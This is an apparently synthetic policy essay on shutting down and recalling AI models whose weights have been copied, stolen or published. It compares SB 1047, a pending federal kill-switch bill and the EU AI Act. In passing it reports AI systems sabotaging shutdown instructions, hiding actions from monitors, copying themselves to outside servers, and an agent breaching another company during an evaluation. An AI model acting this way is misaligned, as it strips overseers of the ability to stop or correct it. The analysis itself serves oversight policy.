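# Emergency shutdown and recall of AI models when copies exist outside the developer's control

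## What it means to shut down, withdraw or recall an AI model

An emergency shutdown stops an AI model from running. A recall retrieves, disables or destroys copies that other people already hold. Many proposals for governing AI rely on at least one of these powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), would require US developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear what a switch would shut off. Better drafting could settle some of that, but the rest of the difficulty arises because a model is a file and can be copied as easily as any other.

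### Weights, inference and supply

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and runs inference, in which the computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights to produce the next fragment of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't alter the weights or require contact with the developer, so a copy can be used repeatedly, even on a network with no internet connection. The main limit is hardware. The largest models need servers full of specialised chips, so a laptop owner who downloads one can do little with it.

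Someone who holds the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to make it better at a particular task. The result, called a derivative, is a new file with somewhat different weights and most of the old abilities. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, warns that fine-tuning might raise a model's abilities in some fields to a dangerous level. It also notes that a common method of training against harmful answers makes a model less likely to give them without removing the underlying ability. Someone else could presumably reverse that training. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can stop offering it or withdraw a particular fine-tuned version, but it can't stop a person from fine-tuning a copy elsewhere or withdraw the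 result.

How much a developer can stop depends on how it supplies the model. Most people use hosted models. They send requests over a network, and the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. Without shutting a hosted model down, the developer can ban some users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter the answers, reduce how much text the model can process at once, or cut the model off from outside tools. *Deployment Corrections* describes all of these measures for developers who supply their models this way.

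A developer may license a model for private deployment to customers, such as banks or defence ministries, that do not want their data to leave the building. The customer runs a copy on machines that it owns or rents, and a contract governs what it may do with the model. The developer can stop the copy remotely only if it built in a way to do so before delivery. Otherwise, it can only sue the customer for breach of contract.

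The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file for anyone to download. It may attach a licence and can remove the file from its own website, but neither step stops a copy already running on someone else's computer.

### Five acts that often pass for one

Even specialists use these terms loosely. *Deployment Corrections* lists four measures under "shutdown": taking a model off the market, cutting power to the part of a data centre that hosts it, destroying the model and its associated data, and barring its return until an independent review approves. These measures differ greatly in what they leave in place, so it helps to use separate terms for them.

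Shutdown, in the narrow sense, means stopping a model from running. Whoever operates the machines has to do this. For a hosted model, that is the developer or its cloud partner, and for a private deployment it is usually the customer. A government can issue a halt order, which is an order to stop training, offering or running a model, but the operator must still carry it out. The weights remain after a shutdown, so the model can be started again.

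Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives an example. On June 12 the company received an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and access began to return on July 1. Anthropic could stop access for nineteen days and then restore it because it still held the weights and customers had only ever used the models over a network.

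*Deployment Corrections* compares this kind of stop to emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants, financial markets and elevators, where operators halt the whole affected system before a failure becomes a catastrophe. The comparison holds for a hosted model, but less well once copies are outside the developer's control, because a reactor is in one place, known to its operator. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, limited the term "full shutdown" to copies and derivatives under the developer's control.

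Withdrawal ends the supply of a model to new users. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it, for AI systems, as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The developer and any distributor or website that passes the model on must all act. Copies that customers already have keep working. A developer can withdraw and shut down a hosted model in one step, because users never had copies of it. Withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't shut it down, because thousands of copies can keep running after the download page is removed.

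Recall targets copies that others already hold. The EU AI Act defines it as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers (the organisations that use it) have received. An attempt that reaches hardly anyone is therefore still a recall. The developer cannot carry out a recall alone, because each holder must cooperate or someone must find the holder's machine and disable it. "Return" is also an odd word for a file, since a customer who sends back the weights, unlike one who sends back a faulty heater, still has them until the customer deletes every copy and backup.

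Deprecation is a developer's planned retirement of a hosted model, commonly in favour of a newer one. The developer may keep the model's weights in storage rather than delete them. To a user, deprecation can look just like a shutdown because requests stop working, but the developer chooses and announces the date, so customers have time to move. An emergency shutdown gives them no such time and can break the products they have built on the model. *Deployment Corrections* warns that in certain industries the consequences could include deaths. The paper's two examples of quick removals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, happened before many customers depended on either model.

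Deletion destroys the weights, and each holder must delete its own copies. A developer's copies include backups, intermediate versions saved during training, and anything on a cloud partner's disks. A developer that deletes all of these can no longer restart the model, though it could train a similar one with the same data and code. Copies elsewhere are unaffected. Outsiders will also find it hard to confirm a deletion, because a holder can show an empty disk without proving that no other copy exists.

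### How a copy gets outside the developer's control

An outside copy is one that the developer has no technical means to stop. It may be identical to the original or a derivative. Security staff worry most about theft. An intruder can break into the developer's network and copy the model file, or an employee or contractor with legitimate access can take a copy. Because the developer still has its own copy, it may not learn of the theft for some time. A thief who went to great effort or took large risks also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

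A leak happens when the developer trusts a customer or research partner with the weights and that person or a colleague passes them on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The developer knows whom it gave the weights to, but not who received them next.

Without any wrongdoing, a developer may deliberately publish a model's weights because it decides that the benefits are worth the loss of control. That decision may be right for the model at release, but someone could later discover a dangerous ability or add one by fine-tuning. Finally, a model that works as an agent, with access to networks and passwords, could copy its own weights to an outside machine. A privately deployed copy counts as an outside copy from delivery if the developer kept no means of stopping it, even if it never leaks.

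*Deployment Corrections* describes an invented scenario in which the leak of one model leads to the shutdown of another. The weights of Company B's most powerful model, "OpenModel", leak, and a week later the paper treats the model as effectively open-source. People use OpenModel to devise prompt injection attacks, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards, against a more capable model hosted by Company C. Company C cannot patch the holes fast enough, so it removes all access to its model, trains new defences with the help of a copy of OpenModel, and then restores the service. Company C can do this because it still controls access to its own model. OpenModel remains available throughout, and nobody in the scenario tries to get it back.

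### What product recalls achieve, and why weights differ

People's expectations of a "recall" come from cars and household goods. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator, write to the owners and offer a free remedy. Cars are close to the best case for a recall because they are large and registered, their owners have addresses, and the owner gets a better car. Even so, the *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that 61 percent of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rate was lowest in 2015, at 52 percent, and highest in 2022, at 69 percent.

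The completion rate of a vehicle recall depends heavily on whether the manufacturer still knows who owns the vehicle. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84 percent when the oldest vehicle was at most three years old and 34 percent when the oldest was four to nine years old. It rose to 63 percent for recalls that included even older cars, so age alone doesn't explain the differences. NHTSA suggests that newer cars do better partly because they go back to dealers for servicing and the dealers have the first buyer's contact details. Those details no longer identify the owner once a car is resold. Completion was also higher when a remedy was available sooner. Roughly 80 percent of vehicles received the remedy when owners heard within 60 days that it was available, compared with roughly 50 percent when it took a year.

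NHTSA divides the number of vehicles remedied by the number recalled, excluding vehicles that manufacturers report as exported, scrapped or stolen. The 61 percent therefore describes cars that somebody had a reasonable chance of reaching. This bears directly on stolen weights, because the rate leaves out stolen cars instead of counting them as failures.

Recalls are less effective for consumer goods, at least once consumers have them. At a 2017 workshop, staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) presented figures from 865 closed cases, published in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). Firms had corrected about 65 percent of all the products, and *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) repeats this figure. But it includes stock in factories, warehouses and shops. The rate for products already in consumers' hands was about 6 percent. Recalls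 mostly work on goods that have not yet been sold, and a developer similarly has the most control over copies of a model that are still on its own servers.

Contact details again made a large difference. The consumer rate was about 50 percent where a firm could notify all or nearly all buyers directly, and 6 percent where it had to rely on a press release. The rate also varied with price, from 4 percent for products under $20 to about 32 percent for those at $10,000 or more. Some of the low rates understate how many hazards were removed. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, gives the example of a recalled toy from a fast food meal, which a parent may throw away without being counted. Rates can also be too high, because CPSC staff know how many people asked for a repair kit but not how many installed it.

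A regulator can accept these numbers because each repaired car or discarded toy is one hazard fewer. If a recall reaches 61 of 100 defective cars, the other 39 stay on the road, but their number cannot grow. If a recall reaches 61 of 100 copies of a model, any of the remaining 39 holders can replace the lost copies with identical ones, using only some disk space. The recall may still have done some good if the people who gave up their copies included someone who would have misused them. But the percentage no longer measures how much of the danger is gone, and the danger does not fall with time as it does with cars, which are eventually scrapped.

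The people who hold copies are also harder to reach. They do not register downloads as they would cars, and a derivative may circulate under another name. For private deployments, the developer does have a customer list, and the jump from 6 to 50 percent in the consumer figures suggests that such a list helps a lot. But the list does not include people who got the file from a customer.

The largest difference between recalling a car and recalling a model may be the holder's motive. A car owner who ignores a recall letter is busy or sceptical, and a regulator can try to change that with reminders and incentives. A thief took the weights to have the model, and so does not want a remedy that disables it. Many honest users of an open-weight model would also be reluctant, because they have built something on it. The developer can offer them a safer version, but the new file does not overwrite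 the old one.

In its handbook for companies, the CPSC asks them to retrieve as many hazardous products as possible, and recalls of ordinary products aren't considered pointless when they miss some. But a single missed copy of an AI model can be used to make many more. This raises the questions of whether a power that reaches only some copies is worth having and what should be done about the rest.

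## What laws and bills allow governments to shut down

Legislators have mostly written shutdown powers as duties on the developer, so these powers tend not to cover copies outside the developer's control. The drafts share the nickname "kill switch", but they differ in how they treat those copies, depending on how they define a few terms. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in 2024 but never became law. The federal AI Kill Switch Act is still in a House committee. The EU AI Act is in force and lets a regulator require a recall, but it doesn't specify what recalling a model would involve.

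### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Section 22602(k) defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

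The bill's definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies of a model as well as copies that someone had fine-tuned, altered in other ways or combined with other software. Unmodified copies were included because of a loophole in an earlier draft, which had exempted derivatives from most of the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered onto other hardware and claim the exemption. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives as well. After that, the shutdown duty depended mainly on whether the developer controlled a copy, and much less on whether the file had been changed.

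Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer, with their own shutdown duty. The clause on lighter fine-tuning appears to contain a drafting error. It covers jobs that use no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1,000. The committee's June draft did not have this cost condition.

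The phrase "controlled by a developer" was added to California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) after the bill was introduced. The version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February defined full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. Read broadly, this would have required a developer to have a way to stop copies on anybody's machine, which is impossible for weights that it has published.

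By early June the draft had replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people had received under a licence that was neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately, as is typical of open-source licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was difficult to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then substituted a three-part definition close to the final one. It explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model, and that derivatives outside the developer's control would not count. The committee said people who download open models could "rest easy" because the files would contain no "immutable kill switch". This draft applied the condition of control only to derivatives, and the final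 text extended it to covered models.

These changes removed a duty developers could not meet, but they also removed any obligation concerning the copies a developer would find hardest to stop. The sponsors' guide to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, explains that copies of a released model in other people's hands "are not controlled by the developer", so the shutdown requirement does not extend to them. It adds that developers could choose how to perform a shutdown.

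Published weights were therefore an easy case, but a licensed copy in a customer's data centre would have been harder because the bill never defined "controlled". If the developer had only a contract to rely on, a court would have had to decide whether the contract amounted to control.

SB 1047 also gave no official a direct power to order a shutdown. The developer had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would shut a model down, and had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. If the developer broke the law, the Attorney General could sue. Under the committee's June draft, the remedies included a court order for a full shutdown and the deletion of a model and its weights. Orrick (2024), a law firm, described a similar list in July, again limited to models that developers controlled. The final bill replaced these specific remedies with injunctions and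 any other relief that a court found appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered the developer to shut a model down, but the order could not have made the developer stop copies outside its control.

### What SB 1047 did about stolen weights

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. These incidents included the theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not require anyone to do anything specific about the missing copy after the report. Its main protection against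 theft was the duty to secure the weights beforehand, including against well-resourced attackers.

The bill also placed separate duties on operators of computing clusters, which came closer to covering someone who had stolen a model. It defined a cluster as machines that share a very fast data-centre network and can together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to have policies for identifying the customer, recording their means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from, and assessing whether they intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models". The June draft had mentioned only training. Adding "operate" extended the clause to customers who ran a model that someone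 else had trained, whether or not they had a right to the weights.

These duties would have applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a finished model needs far less. A cluster at the bill's minimum speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Four servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each have enough memory to hold a model of a trillion weights at two bytes apiece, but together they perform very roughly 4×10^16 operations per second, so they would need about eighty years to reach 10^26. The bill set no time limit for "sufficient to train", but no sensible operator would treat a customer renting those four servers as able to train a covered model. A thief could therefore have run a stolen copy for private use without triggering even the identity check, though one who served the model to a very large number of people might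 have needed enough machines to trigger it.

The cluster operator was also required only to have the switch, and nothing in the section allowed an official to order its use. The civil penalty for an operator's first violation was at most $50,000. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations.

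Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so none of these duties took effect (Governor of California, 2024).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would create the direct power that SB 1047 lacked. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to stop a model in circumstances determined by the bill's definitions.

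A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates the technology, or a system that includes it, and makes the technology available to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A company that operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

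If "such technology" means the particular model, the revenue test would delay coverage of new models. A company that launched its most powerful model in January would have no revenue from that model in the previous year, so the order could not apply to it until the following January at the earliest. If the phrase covers all of a company's qualifying models together, the delay would affect only new developers. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, which might solve the problem.

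The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds, all outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) and other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
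- conduct by the technology that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

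An incident need not have hurt anyone. The list of incidents includes a model gaining access to its own weights, but not a person stealing them. This is a large difference from SB 1047, which treated both theft and escape as reportable incidents.

An order issued after the Secretary finds an incident would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. It could require the company to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or shut the technology down. The company would already have to maintain the technical means to do each of these. When setting the standard for those means, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

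A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has been running. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and makes a mistaken order reversible, but the company still holds copies that somebody could steal during the shutdown.

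The company must comply with the order even while contesting it. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the petition is denied if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days. A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine for defiance is more than fourteen times that income. That is a serious threat to a company that has assets in the United States and wants to keep operating there.

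### A thief under the federal bill

If someone stole the weights of a covered model and ran a copy on private machines without offering it to anyone, the bill would not require the developer to report the theft, because theft is not a covered incident. The thief would not be a covered entity, because they have no customers and do not have $500 million in revenue. If they used the model only for personal purposes, the bill's exemption for such use would also apply. The Secretary could investigate, using subpoenas in the United States and whatever the law allows abroad, but could not order anyone to stop the copy.

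If the thief used the model in an attack that killed ten people, this might be a covered incident, because the bill counts conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend. The thief, as operator, intended the attack, but the developer did not. A stricter reading would require that neither intended it, and then deliberate misuse would never count. Even on the broader reading, the order would go to "the covered entity at issue", which could only be the developer. The government could make the developer shut down its hosted service, but the thief's copy would keep running. If the thief instead opened a public service, the thief would meet the first two tests of a covered entity, but the revenue test would still exclude any ordinary criminal business.

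The federal bill is less clear about published weights. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention copies, derivatives or control. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". This could mean only the systems that the company itself runs, or it could mean the technology wherever it runs, in which case a covered company that published its weights could never comply. The first draft of SB 1047 had the same ambiguity, which troubled open-source developers, and California's legislators took six months to remove it. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, so the department might end up settling the question. A developer that only publishes files would probably not be a covered entity, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

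The bill may also not cover the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The breach began during an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill doesn't cover structured testing or systems that a company does not offer to others. The government could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply because an agent that breaks into another company has left the controlled environment that red-teaming requires. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the exclusion for systems not offered to others would still be an obstacle.

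In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and will have to be reintroduced. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill in the Senate, and that senators expected no movement on it or on two other AI bills.

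### The EU's power to require a recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request, where necessary and appropriate, that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The provider is usually the model's developer. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on August 2, 2026. An amendment that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

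On its face, this goes further than either American bill, because a recall concerns copies that have already left the provider. The Act's definitions make this less clear. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI *systems*, the finished products that people use, whereas Article 93 applies both terms to *models*. The Commission would presumably apply the same definitions to models, so a recall would concern only deployers to whom the provider had made the model available.

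Two terms in that definition exclude some of the people who hold copies. "Deployer" does not cover someone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, such as a hobbyist with a downloaded model. "Made available" means supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so it covers weights that a company publishes as part of its business but not weights that someone stole from it.

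The provider also has to attempt the recall itself, with whatever means it has. For an open-weight model, these might be little more than a public notice and an appeal to hosting sites. The Act leaves open whether the Commission would accept that as compliance or consider a recall pointless to request. The power applies to the EU market, so a provider could comply and keep offering the same model elsewhere.

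Other provisions let authorities act directly against whoever holds a copy. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules, can act against an AI system that poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can require the system's "operator", which can be a deployer or distributor as well as a provider, to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. An authority could use this against a company that runs a dangerous derivative in its own product, even if the original developer couldn't stop it. But the authority has to know who is running the derivative, which is likely for a bank or hospital and unlikely for an anonymous user.

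### Deletion orders, incident reports and California's second attempt

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has in some cases gone further than a shutdown and required companies to delete models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, required the company to delete facial recognition models and algorithms developed with users' photos and videos. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and about what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

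These orders show that an American regulator can require a company to destroy a model, whereas H.R. 9917 would require the company to preserve it. But the FTC acted because of how the companies had collected or used people's data, and it would not obviously have a case if a model were dangerous for some other reason. The Rite Aid order also relied on the company knowing which vendors had its images and being able to write to them, and the vendors had no strong reason to refuse. If a model were stolen, the developer would not know whom to contact, and the thief would have a strong reason to refuse.

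Incident-reporting laws do less than this but might give officials an early warning. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, created a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as the Governor of California (2025) announced. The law covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before it has caused such harm does not have to report it under that provision, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. The narrower duty is unfortunate because the weeks after a theft are probably when investigators have the best chance of finding the copy before it spreads. Illinois's SB 315 also contains incident-reporting duties. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori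 Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations of this kind, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but she had not published its text by late November.

California may yet revisit shutdown requirements. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order does not require a shutoff, but according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, it asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and listed the proposals under consideration, including a requirement that companies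 develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models. The announcement leaves open whether the shutoff would cover released or licensed copies, so the advisers may have to revisit the 2024 argument.

Governments can also stop a model under laws unrelated to AI safety, as the June 2026 export control directive to Anthropic showed.

### One model, five copies

An invented case makes the differences easier to compare. A US company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and earns $1 billion from it the following year. It offers the model as a service from its own servers. A cloud company runs a second copy in its own data centres and resells access. A European bank has a third copy on its premises under a negotiated licence, and the developer cannot turn it off remotely. The developer has also fine-tuned the model for scientific work and published that derivative for anyone to download.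 A contractor has stolen a copy of the original and runs it at home.

If the hosted model hides some of its actions from the developer's monitoring system outside a test, that is a covered incident under H.R. 9917. This example assumes that it also gives the Commission grounds to act.

| Copy | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes. The developer must be able to stop it | Yes. The Secretary can order the developer to stop it | Yes, for supply in the EU |
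| Cloud reseller's copy | Yes, if the developer controls it | Probably, through the developer or a reseller that earns enough | Yes, for supply in the EU |
| Bank's private copy | Probably not, without a remote switch | Unclear. The developer must try to notify the bank | Yes, through a recall or an order to the bank |
| Published derivative | No, for copies that others hold | Unclear for the developer. Most holders are outside the bill | Partly. Organisations are within reach, hobbyists are not |
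| Stolen copy | No shutdown duty, but a duty to report the theft | No | Not through a recall |

Whether a government can shut down the reseller's copy depends on arrangements that outsiders rarely see. If the developer manages the software on the reseller's machines, it can stop the copy, and all three texts clearly apply. If the reseller manages everything, the developer may have only a contract to rely on. The federal bill might then apply to the reseller directly, because the reseller also operates the model and offers it to others, and a large cloud company might earn $500 million a year from it, enough to be a covered entity. A smaller reseller would not be covered, so the Secretary would have to order the developer to cut it off, which might not work if the contract was unclear.

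The EU has by far the strongest power over the bank's copy. The bank is a deployer that is easy to locate, already has a supervisor, and has much to lose by ignoring an order. It is not a covered entity under the federal bill because it doesn't offer the model to anyone, so an American order would reach it only as a notice from the developer. The bank would probably act on that notice, even without a legal duty, once it learned that the developer had shut down the same model everywhere else. If the developer had built in a remote off switch before delivery, there would also have been a good case that the bank's copy was "controlled by a developer", even under SB 1047.

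Governments' power over the thousands of copies of the published derivative depends on who runs each copy and where. The developer can take down its download page and stop its own instances, and the EU could require at least that much. A market surveillance authority could send an order to a hospital in Lyon that uses the derivative in a diagnostic tool, but not to a student there who runs it on a personal machine, at least not as a deployer. A company in Brazil is outside the EU's reach unless it supplies the European market.

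The contractor's copy is the only one that a government could not shut down under any of the three texts. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft to the Attorney General, but only if the developer noticed it and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Prosecutors could still use ordinary criminal law, since stealing trade secrets and breaking into computers are crimes in the United States and most other countries. A court can authorise the police to seize the machine, but prosecutors would need a suspect and an address before they could ask for a warrant.

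## The case for a shutdown power over the developer's own copies

Supporters of a shutdown power want it because most people use the copies that a developer controls, though they don't expect it to stop a contractor who runs a stolen model at home. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order, the model had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners ran. Somebody with the same weights and a few rented machines could serve only a tiny fraction of that number. SB 1047's sponsors accepted a power limited to the developer's copies in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act is based on much the same judgment.

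### The sponsors' argument

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no statute guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of human control (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). SB 1047 would have provided that guarantee in California, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

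Lieu argues that the gap matters more now because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, an agent can do harm directly and continue until someone stops it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. If a model succeeded, the proposed power would not reach the new copy, so Chaudhry's example supports a switch that can stop a model before it copies itself.

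Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to the brakes that let a car go fast, and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That would give developers a commercial reason to build the switch without a law. *Deployment Corrections* offers a better reason to require it by law: a company that pulls a dangerous model loses customers, while a less careful rival keeps selling. A duty on every large developer wouldn't prevent that loss, but it would prevent a company from saving money by never building the switch.

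The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence of how voters would react to an actual shutdown, because supporting the capability does not mean agreeing to lose a service they depend on.

### How a developer stops a hosted model

A request to a hosted model contains the model's name and a key, a long password that identifies the customer's account. Software at the endpoint, the network address where the developer accepts requests, checks the key, looks up which machines have the model loaded, and forwards the text to one of them. The quickest way to stop the model is to change the lookup so that the model's name no longer matches any machine. Every new request then fails, though the weights can stay in the chips' memory. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to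 a retired Claude model returns a 404 error, the code that web servers use for a missing page.

Engineers have to cut off every way of accessing the model. It may be available under both a dated and an undated name, and customers may be using fine-tuned versions of it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base model, but it tells customers they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. A model that has been removed from the standard service can therefore still be running for some customers, and an emergency shutdown would have to include them.

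Blocking particular keys or accounts is a narrower measure, and its effectiveness depends on how well the developer knows its customers. The June order covered foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A key identifies an account, which may belong to a company with thousands of employees, and a banned user can try to open another account.

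Cloud companies resell the same model through their own endpoints, with their own keys, so the developer may have to ask them to cut off access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), an outage record, reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, effective the same day. Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time. This was quick for a chain of several companies, all of which had an obvious reason to cooperate.

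Shutting down a model is messier when agents are running on it. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, sometimes for hours, and uses each answer to choose its next action. When the developer shuts down the model, the agent's next call fails and it stops mid-task, perhaps with half of a customer's files moved. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail while new requests fell back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Shutting down the model also does not undo what its agents have already done, such as sending a payment or installing a program that runs without the model.

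A fallback model keeps dependent products working during a shutdown. The outage tracker Pulsetic (2026) recorded that Notion, a workplace software company, disabled Fable 5 and switched customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. A fallback helps only if the older model lacks the fault that prompted the shutdown, and in the first hours the developer may not know whether it does.

All these steps stop customers from using the model, but the developer's staff may be running other copies for research and testing. To stop the model completely, the developer must also end those jobs, unload the weights from memory and restrict access to the stored files.

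### Milder responses and who may order them

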